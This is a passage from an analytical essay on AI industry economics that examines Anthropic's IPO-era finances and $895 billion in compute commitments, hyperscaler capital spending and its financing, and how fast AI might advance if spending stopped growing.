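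The adjustment mostly concerns convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can swap the loan for shares at today's price. If the company's value triples, those shares are worth $3 billion, and the company has to record a loss of about $2 billion. The loss arises only because the company has become more valuable, and no cash leaves the company. Its other shareholders do bear a cost, because the investor gets shares for a third of their current price. In 2025, charges of this kind made up $34.3 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss.

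Cash is a better measure of how much money Anthropic has used. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, as Mowshowitz notes, so it had used less than $10 billion since its founding in 2021. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that free cash flow was about $3.45 billion in the first half of the year.

Free cash flow was positive partly because Anthropic rents its data centers. Its capital expenditure for the half-year was only $482 million. It now plans to buy chips for some of the data centers it rents, and chips and other equipment account for about 80% of a data center's cost. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) forecasts that these purchases will absorb much of the cash the company would otherwise generate.

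### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It mainly blamed the price of short-term compute, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

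The donation charges were more than three times the loss. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But the rise in compute costs matters more for the future. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic used an additional $5 billion of short-term compute, about half its compute bill for the quarter. Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter.

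### Price cuts and newer models

Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by another $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites figures from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

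Customers still pay more for better models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of what Vercel's customers spent on models. These developers seem to use cheap models for much of their work and pay extra for the rest.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. This supports Patel's argument that a developer has to keep releasing new models to keep its income. But it doesn't prove that customers would leave if the releases stopped. Many may switch to the newest Claude because it is better and costs no more. Without a new release, they might have kept paying for the old one.

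### What the $895 billion covers

Anthropic has agreed to buy far more compute than it uses today. As of September 30, it had $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some payments due as late as 2045. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists the largest partners as Broadcom (about $161 billion in equipment leases), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion).

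News reports gave several lower totals, partly because the October prospectus left the overall figure blank, so journalists had to add up individual contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) warns against comparing the new total directly with an earlier estimate that covered only ten years.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
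|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Compute agreements made since the end of 2025 | Hindustan Times |
| about $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years | Mowshowitz |
| at least $518 billion | Expected infrastructure spending over a decade, reported in September | Observer |
| $630 billion | Seven large contracts described in the October prospectus | Tully |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases on September 30 | Nolan |
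| $900.9 billion | The same, as updated on November 10 | Observer |

Anthropic might not have to pay all of the $895.4 billion. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion is conditional or falls under contracts that can end early. For example, from early 2027 Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. It now pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, up from the $1.25 billion in SpaceX's filing.

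It may also spend more than the total. That total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips, and more than $20 billion on chips from AMD, because those deals have no fixed price. Including these amounts would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic warns investors that its spending "may not result in increased revenue or growth in our business" and that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. Its founders are more confident in the same document, writing that the spending plans "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" but that AI's exponential progress justifies them.

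### How much revenue the commitments require

Spread evenly over ten years, $895.4 billion is about $90 billion a year. If compute is 55% of revenue, as it was in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need about $163 billion a year in revenue, 2.4 times its third-quarter annual rate of $68 billion. That share is a reasonable assumption because Anthropic nearly broke even at that level, with an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion.

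But Anthropic's payments will be unequal. The Standard reports that about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion in total before the end of 2030. The table shows how the payment schedule affects the required revenue, again assuming that compute is 55% of revenue.

| Schedule | Payments per year | Revenue needed per year | Multiple of third-quarter rate |
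|---|---|---|---|
| Even payments over ten years | $90 billion | $163 billion | 2.4 |
| Even payments through 2045 | $47 billion | $85 billion | 1.2 |
| Reported schedule, October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | $127 billion | 1.9 |
| Reported schedule, October 2027 to December 2030 | $116 billion | $211 billion | 3.1 |
| Reported schedule, 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | $54 billion | 0.8 |

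Under the reported schedule, the heaviest payments on these commitments fall between late 2027 and the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, those payments would exceed Anthropic's revenue by almost $50 billion a year. The commitments would be easy to meet if Anthropic could spread them through 2045, because its revenue in October was already running at close to the required rate. The low figure for the years after 2030 includes only contracts signed so far, and Anthropic would probably sign more.

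To earn $127 billion in the year to September 2027, Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by about 27% every quarter. It grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If it sustained the 27% rate for a year, growth of about 11% a year would then be enough to average $211 billion through 2030. Wider adoption of existing models might be enough for that slower growth, but it seems less likely to produce the 2.6-fold increase that the commitments require first.

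Ashika Institutional Equities, a brokerage cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026), estimates that Anthropic could break even with $1.20 to $1.25 of revenue per dollar of committed compute, which would lower the ten-year figure from $163 billion a year to around $110 billion. This looks optimistic because it leaves at most a fifth of revenue for all other costs, and Anthropic spent 19% of its revenue on sales, marketing and distribution partners alone in the first half of 2026.

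### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's chances of growing another 27% a quarter depend partly on why its growth fell from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearly saturated.

There is some evidence for this. Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models, have been pushing their staff to use in-house tools. Many companies have also begun to limit how much their engineers spend on AI. Blodget calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew only 4% in September.

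The other main explanation is that Anthropic ran short of compute. Customers wanted more than it could supply from the capacity it had booked, so it bought the $5 billion of short-term compute. It would have had no reason to pay extra for this if it had spare capacity. But Anthropic was using most of its compute for research, so the shortage was partly its own choice.

The accounts allow a rough check on whether limited capacity explains the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. Its compute bill rose about 77% between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose only 47%. The amount of compute grew by less than the bill because short-term compute costs more. If it cost 50% more than the rest, the amount of compute would also have grown about 47%, and limited capacity could explain the slowdown by itself. If the premium was lower, Anthropic would have earned less from each unit of compute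 than before, because of weaker demand, lower prices or more use of compute for research. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown, since revenue would still have grown only 52% without the $600 million reduction.

Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic's models had also fallen behind. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, has risen tenfold since early August. If customers left because a competitor had a better model, the slowdown hurts Anthropic but supports the view that better models earn more.

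Anthropic's revenue growth recovered in October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that annualized revenue rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later. Growth of 14% a month compounds to about 48% a quarter, which matches Anthropic's third-quarter pace. This recovery counts against saturation, which should have kept growth low. It is consistent with both an easing compute shortage and Mowshowitz's prediction that the new Opus 5.5 would win customers back.

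One month is not much evidence, though. Anthropic says seasonal patterns can affect its revenue, and part of the October increase may come from customers returning from summer holidays. The Irish Times notes that such patterns usually appear in mature businesses, not in ones growing this fast.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know less about its finances. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion.

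OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025, and Anthropic spent $2.75. Anthropic's accounts improved only in 2026.

OpenAI does not seem to have made the same improvement. A Business Today headline from November 2026 reported OpenAI revenue of $10 billion and losses of $10.9 billion. The headline doesn't specify the period or the kind of loss, and a net loss could include accounting charges like Anthropic's. But OpenAI's July projections also suggest a weaker position, because the revenue it expects through 2030 would not quite cover its compute bill.

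OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June but has since postponed it to 2027. The Los Angeles Times links the delay to growing safety risks, while Yeni Şafak says OpenAI first wants to see how investors receive Anthropic. Because these reports disagree, the delay is weak evidence about how OpenAI's business is doing.

### Whether customers gain

Anthropic's revenue is some evidence of what its customers gain, because most of them can stop paying at any time. In the first half of 2026, 83% of its revenue came from usage charges rather than subscriptions. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies don't usually increase their spending that much on something they find useless. But a year-over-year comparison would barely show a slowdown that began in July.

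Customers can also misjudge what they gain. "Tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, became a craze among staff at some companies in early 2026, and the spending limits that followed suggest that some of this use was not worth the money. Anthropic's customer base is also narrow, with five customers providing about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Meta and Microsoft, two of its biggest users, also develop AI, so some of this revenue depends on the same investment boom as Anthropic's funding.

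Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter, reviewed the customer stories in Anthropic's prospectus and found the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and life sciences but weak elsewhere. Anthropic had reason to pick its best examples, so the weak ones suggest that typical results in those other fields are no better. This matters for the commitments because Anthropic is counting on a much larger market than software. It values knowledge work worldwide in 2025 at more than $40 trillion. The $211 billion a year it needs by the end of the decade is only about half a percent of that, but it will be hard to reach if AI remains most useful to programmers.

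Even large gains for Anthropic's customers would hardly show in national statistics yet. If all the customers were American and got $2 of benefit for every dollar they spent, the total at the third-quarter rate of spending would be about $136 billion a year. That is less than half a percent of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, and economists would struggle to separate it from ordinary changes in productivity. At revenue of $211 billion a year, the same benefit per dollar would come to about 1.4% of the economy, which should be much easier to detect.

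## Whether the money can keep growing

Frontier developers rent most of their computing capacity, so hyperscalers and their investors pay for much of the construction long before they receive any rent. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, and not far below what they spent in all of 2024. The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 as a whole.

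Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts annual spending by hyperscalers at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, which is growth of 73% and then 87%. Part of that growth comes from higher prices, which add no computing capacity. When Meta raised its 2026 forecast in the spring, Zuckerberg attributed most of the increase to costlier components, especially memory, according to InfoCom's *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026).

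Published totals for 2026 differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different companies. A Goldman Sachs estimate in UDN's *高盛預測 雲端大咖將放緩AI支出* (2026) adds Oracle to Fitzgerald's four. The research firm TrendForce also includes ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some totals include leased equipment, and most include spending unrelated to AI. Goldman tried to isolate AI spending by subtracting what hyperscalers spent in 2022 and adding spending by private and foreign companies, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026).

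| What the total covers | 2026 | 2027 forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion | Fitzgerald |
| The same four and Oracle | about $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | UDN |
| Nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | Telecompaper |
| AI investment worldwide | $1.02 trillion | – | Financial Express |

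Goldman expects spending growth at the five American companies to slow from about 100% this year to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

Forecasters have underestimated this spending before. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that analysts have raised their 2027 estimates for the five companies by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. Their estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. But the companies could pay for most of the earlier increases with their own cash, and they can now pay for almost no further increases that way.

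### Spending and cash

In the first nine months of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta took in $401.7 billion in cash from operations and spent $257.4 billion on property and equipment, leaving $144.3 billion. In the same months of 2026, their cash from operations grew 24% to $498 billion, but this spending grew 93% to $496.7 billion, leaving $1.3 billion.

By the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, and positive only at Microsoft. Cai and Sriram (2026), in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, report an outflow of $9.1 billion at Alphabet. The previous quarter had been its first negative one as a public company. Alphabet's figure also includes a European fine and chips it is stockpiling to sell. Meta's outflow was $2.1 billion. The $42.4 billion outflow that many headlines gave for Amazon covers twelve months,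 not the quarter.

These companies are still very profitable. In the same quarter, Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9%, its highest ever. A company can report a profit while its cash runs down because it pays for a data center upfront but spreads the cost over many years in its accounts.

The table shows what would happen if spending kept growing 90% a year and cash from operations 24%. It starts from the midpoint of the companies' 2026 guidance and assumes that cash from operations in the fourth quarter equals the average of the first three quarters.

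| Year | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | $0.66 trillion | $0.07 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.39 trillion | $0.82 trillion | $0.56 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.64 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $1.61 trillion |
| 2029 | $5.01 trillion | $1.27 trillion | $3.74 trillion |

The four companies could probably find $560 billion in 2027, though it would be hard. The 2028 shortfall would be much harder to cover. It approaches the $1.88 trillion that all American companies with good credit ratings raised from bonds in the first ten months of 2026, which was already a record. Even if the four companies' cash grew 40% a year, it would cover only half of their 2028 spending. In 2029 they would be spending the equivalent of a sixth of the US economy.

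Comparing AI investment with the size of the economy gives a similar limit. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment equals 1.8% of US output in 2026, and that earlier technology buildouts peaked at 2% to 5%. Two more years of 90% growth would take AI investment to about 6% of output in 2028. So the present rate of growth can perhaps last through 2027, but is very unlikely to last through 2028.

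High spending could last much longer than fast growth. At Goldman's slower growth rates, the four companies would spend about $1.12 trillion in 2027 and $1.26 trillion in 2028. If their cash from operations still grew 24% a year, it would fall short of that spending by about $300 billion in 2027 and $240 billion in 2028. If spending then stopped growing, cash from operations would cover all of it in 2029.

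Other estimates of the shortfall are similar. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027 and have negative cash flow of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24 (2026). That implies about $1 trillion of cash from operations, so the bank must expect operating cash to grow much faster than 24%. Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that an analyst projects a $600 billion gap through 2028, but the analyst assumed total spending of $1.8 trillion, which now looks too low.

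### What cloud customers pay

Cloud computing brings in most of the revenue that could close the gap, and it is growing quickly. In the third quarter, revenue at Amazon's AWS rose 39% to $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, and Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion. A year earlier, Google Cloud had been growing at 34%, according to *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge* (Bloomberg, 2025). Some of that acceleration comes from selling AI chips outright, which Google began to do on a meaningful scale only this year.

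Customers have also committed to spending much more. Google Cloud has a backlog of $561 billion in contracted revenue it has not yet earned, and it expects to earn more than 55% of that within two years. That is an average of at least $154 billion a year, a quarter more than its current annual rate, even without new contracts. Amazon expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

The value of Google's backlog depends on whether its customers can pay. Anthropic's commitments to Google total $121 billion, which is more than a fifth of the backlog if all of it is included. Anthropic can pay in full only if its own revenue keeps growing quickly.

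It is hard to tell how much cloud revenue comes from AI. A headline in Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026) puts 85% of it outside AI. If that share held in the second quarter, when the three largest cloud companies had cloud revenue of $126 billion, about $19 billion came from AI, compared with the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure of $165 billion. This comparison understates the return on AI investment, because customers who run AI also buy more storage and networking, as Amazon's Jassy points out, and because the buildings will earn revenue for many years.

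Goldman estimates that the hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year for the next five years to break even, and says they aren't earning that much yet. Five years at that rate would bring in $1.5 trillion, enough to cover the spending Goldman forecasts for 2027 but less than half of the $3.4 trillion it expects from 2026 through 2028. For strong returns, Goldman thinks people and companies must spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026). That is about 15 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

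### Bonds, leases and new shares

Alphabet and Meta have freed up some money by stopping share buybacks, which cost them more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the new money comes from lenders. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold more than $370.7 billion of bonds by November 4, about a fifth of all US investment-grade issuance this year, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Goldman expects bonds to pay for 35% of hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2027, about the same share as this year.

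The credit rating agency Fitch counts fewer bonds but finds the same trend. *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German summary of Fitch's findings, puts the total at less than $50 billion a year up to 2024, about $108 billion in 2025 and $277 billion by November 11, 2026.

Lenders have started to charge more. A bond due in 2056 that Meta sold in early November paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, up from about 1.3 points for a comparable bond in April. On $25 billion of borrowing, the difference costs $225 million a year. Meta can easily afford that, since it took in $97 billion from operations in nine months. Oracle is in a weaker position. In October, five-year insurance against a default on its debt cost a record 3.25% of the insured amount per year, far more than for Amazon, Alphabet or Meta.

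Leases let companies add capacity without paying for construction. Meta is building data centers in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, but it will invest only 20%, about $8 billion. Outside investors put up the rest, and Meta will pay to use the buildings from 2028 and 2029. In October, an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo similarly agreed to buy chips and lease them to SpaceX for about $40 billion.

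Such promises make companies look less indebted than they are. Alphabet has $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that haven't started. Together these are more than five times its capital expenditure this year. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' potential exposure, including debt and commitments like these, is just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

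Alphabet and Meta are also selling new shares. Alphabet launched its sale in June, and CNA's *Alphabet to raise $84.75 billion in upsized equity offering* lists $34.75 billion in public offerings, $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and $40 billion in gradual sales on the stock market. But about $30 billion of that $40 billion replaces cash that Alphabet uses for taxes on employees' share awards, according to ABC Money's *Alphabet Capital Raise Upsized to $84.75bn* (2026). That leaves about $55 billion in new money.

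In October, Meta announced a plan to raise $97.5 billion by selling equity (Reuters, *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push*, 2026). It had arranged to sell only $37.5 billion of that. This includes $25 billion of ordinary shares, which Meta will be paid for when it delivers them to the banks. The remaining $60 billion depends on a program that Meta (2026) says may never happen.

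Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed on November 19, the largest initial public offering on record according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026). That would cover a little over a year of the payments Anthropic has already promised for compute and infrastructure. Its shares rose 17% that day, while the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows because of worries about AI. So investors were still willing to fund a fast-growing developer even as they became more doubtful about the industry.

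### When suppliers finance their customers

Some of the new money comes from companies that will get it back as sales. Nvidia, for example, said it would buy $3 billion of the new Meta shares. If Meta spends the money on Nvidia's chips, the deal works like this, assuming for illustration that the chips cost Nvidia $1 billion to make:

1. Nvidia pays Meta $3 billion and receives shares.
2. Meta pays the $3 billion back to Nvidia and receives chips.
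3. Nvidia records $3 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit.
4. Nvidia has $1 billion less cash than before, and shares worth $3 billion.

In effect, Nvidia has swapped chips for shares. If Meta later earns enough from the chips to keep its shares at that price, Nvidia will have made $2 billion. If the shares lose half their value, it will have made only $0.5 billion, though it has already reported the full $2 billion as profit.

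Suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Carmakers, for example, lend people money to buy cars, which works because most borrowers repay the loans from wages they earn elsewhere. Financing hides weak demand when customers have little other income and would buy little without the loans.

Nvidia's $3 billion equals only about 2% of Meta's capital expenditure this year, and Meta would almost certainly have bought the chips anyway with its advertising revenue. By contrast, a new cloud company might buy $10 billion of chips a year with $1 billion from its customers and $9 billion from the chipmaker. If the chipmaker stopped paying, the orders would fall by 90%. An investor couldn't tell these two buyers apart from the chipmaker's revenue alone.

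Guarantees can be riskier than investments because they come due when demand is already falling. For example, Nvidia has promised to protect SB Energy if OpenAI abandons the Ohio campus. OpenAI would be most likely to leave if it needed fewer chips, so Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay on the guarantee at the same time.

Rising valuations can also make a supplier look more successful than its sales alone would. For the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $30.3 billion, which included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in Anthropic, a large customer. That gain could reverse if Anthropic's shares fell in value, even if Anthropic kept renting as much capacity.

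Circular financing probably makes demand for chips look somewhat stronger than it is, especially among cloud companies that depend on suppliers for funding. It can't explain most of the spending, because the four largest buyers took in almost $500 billion from their own businesses in nine months.

### Why share prices fell in October

On October 29, after the third-quarter results, Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in its worst trading day ever. Amazon fell 7% and Meta 6%, and the four largest hyperscalers together lost $900 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). In the newspaper's view, investors were comparing the cost of AI capital with its returns for the first time since ChatGPT's launch.

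One of two explanations investors gave Cai and Sriram for Alphabet's fall was the cash outflow and the prospect of more spending. Jeremy Saltsburg of Check Capital said that capital expenditure of $300 billion in 2027 "could potentially scare the market", although analysts were already forecasting about that much.

The other explanation was that revenue growth in Google's search business had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Google attributed the slowdown to people using AI Mode, its search chatbot, which still shows few ads. This is a problem for Alphabet because advertising provides nearly two-thirds of its revenue and helps pay for its data centers. But it isn't evidence of a plateau, since people were switching to AI because they found it useful.

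Microsoft also spends heavily on AI, but its shares rose in late trading after it reported positive free cash flow and better results than analysts expected. This suggests investors objected less to AI spending itself than to companies that could no longer pay for it.

A falling share price doesn't necessarily make a company spend less. Bloomberg described the same fears in October 2025, when Meta's shares fell by as much as 14% after the company warned that its spending would grow. Meta still planned to roughly double its capital expenditure, from $72 billion in 2025 to between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. The October 2026 falls matter more because Alphabet and Meta now rely partly on selling shares, so at a lower price they have to sell more of the company to raise the same amount.

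### How quickly chips lose value

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. Alphabet says about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years.

If a company buys $60 billion of servers, it records a cost of $10 billion a year for six years, while the chipmakers can report their revenue and profit immediately. The industry's combined profits therefore look better during a boom than they will later, as the buyers record the remaining costs.

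Much of that cost has yet to appear. Business Today cites figures from the investment bank Jefferies that put the four hyperscalers' depreciation at $44.5 billion in the second quarter, about a quarter of their capital expenditure. If they kept spending $165 billion a quarter and all put the same share into servers as Alphabet does, depreciation on servers alone would reach about $107 billion a quarter after six years. They would then need much more revenue to keep profits level, even without increasing their spending.

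If better chips made old ones worthless after three years instead of six, the companies would reach that level of depreciation in three years. The same spending would then keep only half as many chips in use, because the companies would have to replace them twice as often.

The hyperscalers will also owe money on many of these chips after they stop using them. According to Fitch, about 61% of the debt they issued in 2026 runs for more than seven years and 28% for more than 20. Such long terms are reasonable for buildings and power equipment, but a company that borrows for 20 years to buy servers that last six years will need to replace them three times before it repays the loan.

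### Power, construction and opposition

Hyperscalers may have trouble spending the money even if investors provide it, because the construction forecast for 2027 is on a scale the industry has never managed. Morgan Stanley estimates that the four largest hyperscalers could add as much as 20 gigawatts of capacity that year, according to Bug's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW* (2026). AWS probably added about 5 gigawatts in its first 18 years. At Abilene's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion.

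Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were delivering capacity later than planned, even though its customers still wanted more than it could supply. UA.News' *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow* (2026) lists advanced chips and electricity as the continuing shortages, and Goldman adds labor and memory. When these shortages delay construction, spending can slow even if demand remains strong, and the companies need to borrow less in a given year.

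The lag between spending and finished capacity varies by company. Morgan Stanley expects at least half of what Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend this year to produce capacity only in 2027 or later, because they are buying land, power equipment and memory in advance. It expects only about 10% of Google's spending this year to take that long.

Opposition to data centers could also cause delays. Fitch warns that Texas, Georgia and Ohio could impose stricter conditions after November's elections. Those three states have more than half of planned US capacity, including several of Stargate's largest sites. Goldman considers the elections only a limited risk to AI investment, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Both can be right, because a state can delay particular sites for years while companies build elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it gave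 up projects.

### The telecom boom

Investors can lose money on a technology that keeps improving. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Global Crossing, which had built a network of undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and its shareholders lost their entire investment. New owners kept the cables running, and internet traffic kept growing.

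The financial historian John Turner calls this a "useful bubble". Mint reports his view that the money lost on railroads in the 19th century and on dot-com companies also paid for important infrastructure to be built sooner. Goldman expects AI spending to take a larger share of the US economy in 2027 than any technology boom since the railroads of the late 19th century.

AI's main investors are better able to survive a crash than the telecom companies were. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that capital expenditure relative to depreciation is already higher than at the dot-com peak, but that AI has not yet developed the financing that made the earlier boom fragile. That could change, because S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers will have negative cash flow after capital spending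 in both 2026 and 2027 and will fill the gap with debt, leases and guarantees.

A financial crash would not show that AI had reached a technical plateau, because models could keep improving after their investors had lost money. AI could also plateau without a crash if companies cut spending while customers kept paying for existing models.

But an AI crash might leave less behind than the telecom crash did. Fiber-optic cable can last for decades, whereas most of the money in a data center goes to chips that its owner expects to replace after six years. Buyers could get bankrupt companies' buildings and power connections cheaply, and finished models would still work, but someone would have to keep buying chips to maintain the same computing capacity for more than a few years.

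## How fast AI would advance if spending stopped growing

Hyperscalers probably can't keep almost doubling their spending after 2027. If spending stopped growing, AI developers would still get more for their money every year, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. How much progress those two improvements could bring on their own is still disputed.

### The growth accounting

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough answer. Each year, budgets for frontier training grow 3.65-fold, a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Multiplying these rates gives the growth in effective compute:

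- With growing spending: 3.65 × 1.37 × 3 = 15-fold a year
- With flat spending: 1.37 × 3 = 4.1-fold a year

Equal gains in capability take equal multiples of effective compute, so growth rates should be compared by their logarithms. If the yearly growth factor fell from 15 to 4.1, developers would keep about half their present pace (ln(4.1)/ln(15) ≈ 0.52), and a gain that now takes one year would take just under two. Under the re-estimated scaling law, the yearly cut in reducible loss would fall from 38% to 22%.

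That would be a marked slowdown but not a plateau. The estimate makes several assumptions:

- Chips keep getting cheaper. If Dettmers is right that they won't, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, which is 41% of the present pace.
- Developers keep dividing their compute between training and other uses as they do now.
- Each multiple of effective compute keeps adding the same amount of capability.
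- Training methods improve as fast as before, although researchers no longer get larger budgets to test them.

A developer could get around the second assumption for a while. If OpenAI raised the share of its research and development compute used for final training runs from about a tenth to half, it could do a run five times as large on the same budget. That increase equals a normal year's growth. But OpenAI could do this only once, and its compute for experiments would fall by almost half.

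Compute would also keep growing for some years after purchases of new chips levelled off, though more slowly each year, because the old chips would still be running. If hyperscalers' capital expenditure stayed at its 2026 level, the same share went to chips, and each dollar bought 37% more computing power every year, then based on Vanguard's spending figures, the computing power installed since 2024 would still grow 88% in 2027, 64% in 2028 and 54% in 2029.

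### Whether better methods need more compute

The assumption about how fast training methods improve matters most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the frontier to tenfold a year for the whole training process. All of them come from years when compute was growing quickly.

Methods can improve without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. But the researchers who found those improvements had more compute for their experiments every year.

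Some methods may also help only in large models. A separate study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If developers stopped scaling up, they would miss the extra benefit of using the same methods in larger models.

Cunningham and colleagues write down an extreme version of this:

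capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both start at 1, doubling A alone doesn't raise capability, doubling T alone doubles it, and doubling both quadruples it. A developer whose methods were already limited by compute would therefore advance only as fast as compute allowed. With flat spending, compute would grow 1.37-fold a year instead of fivefold, and progress would slow to ln(1.37)/ln(5), or about a fifth, of its pace under fivefold growth.

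The same result follows if methods work at any scale but researchers can discover them only by running more experiments. The last row of the table shows this case.

| How methods improve | Effective compute, growing spending | Effective compute, flat spending | Share of pace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 12.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 49% |
| 3-fold a year | 15-fold | 4.1-fold | 52% |
| 10-fold a year | 50-fold | 13.7-fold | 67% |
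| 3-fold now, but in step with compute | 15-fold | 1.7-fold | 20% |

Whether progress in methods depends on compute therefore matters more than how fast methods improve today. If spending stopped growing, AI would probably advance at between a fifth and a half of its present pace, not counting help from AI itself.

### What a slowdown would do to task length

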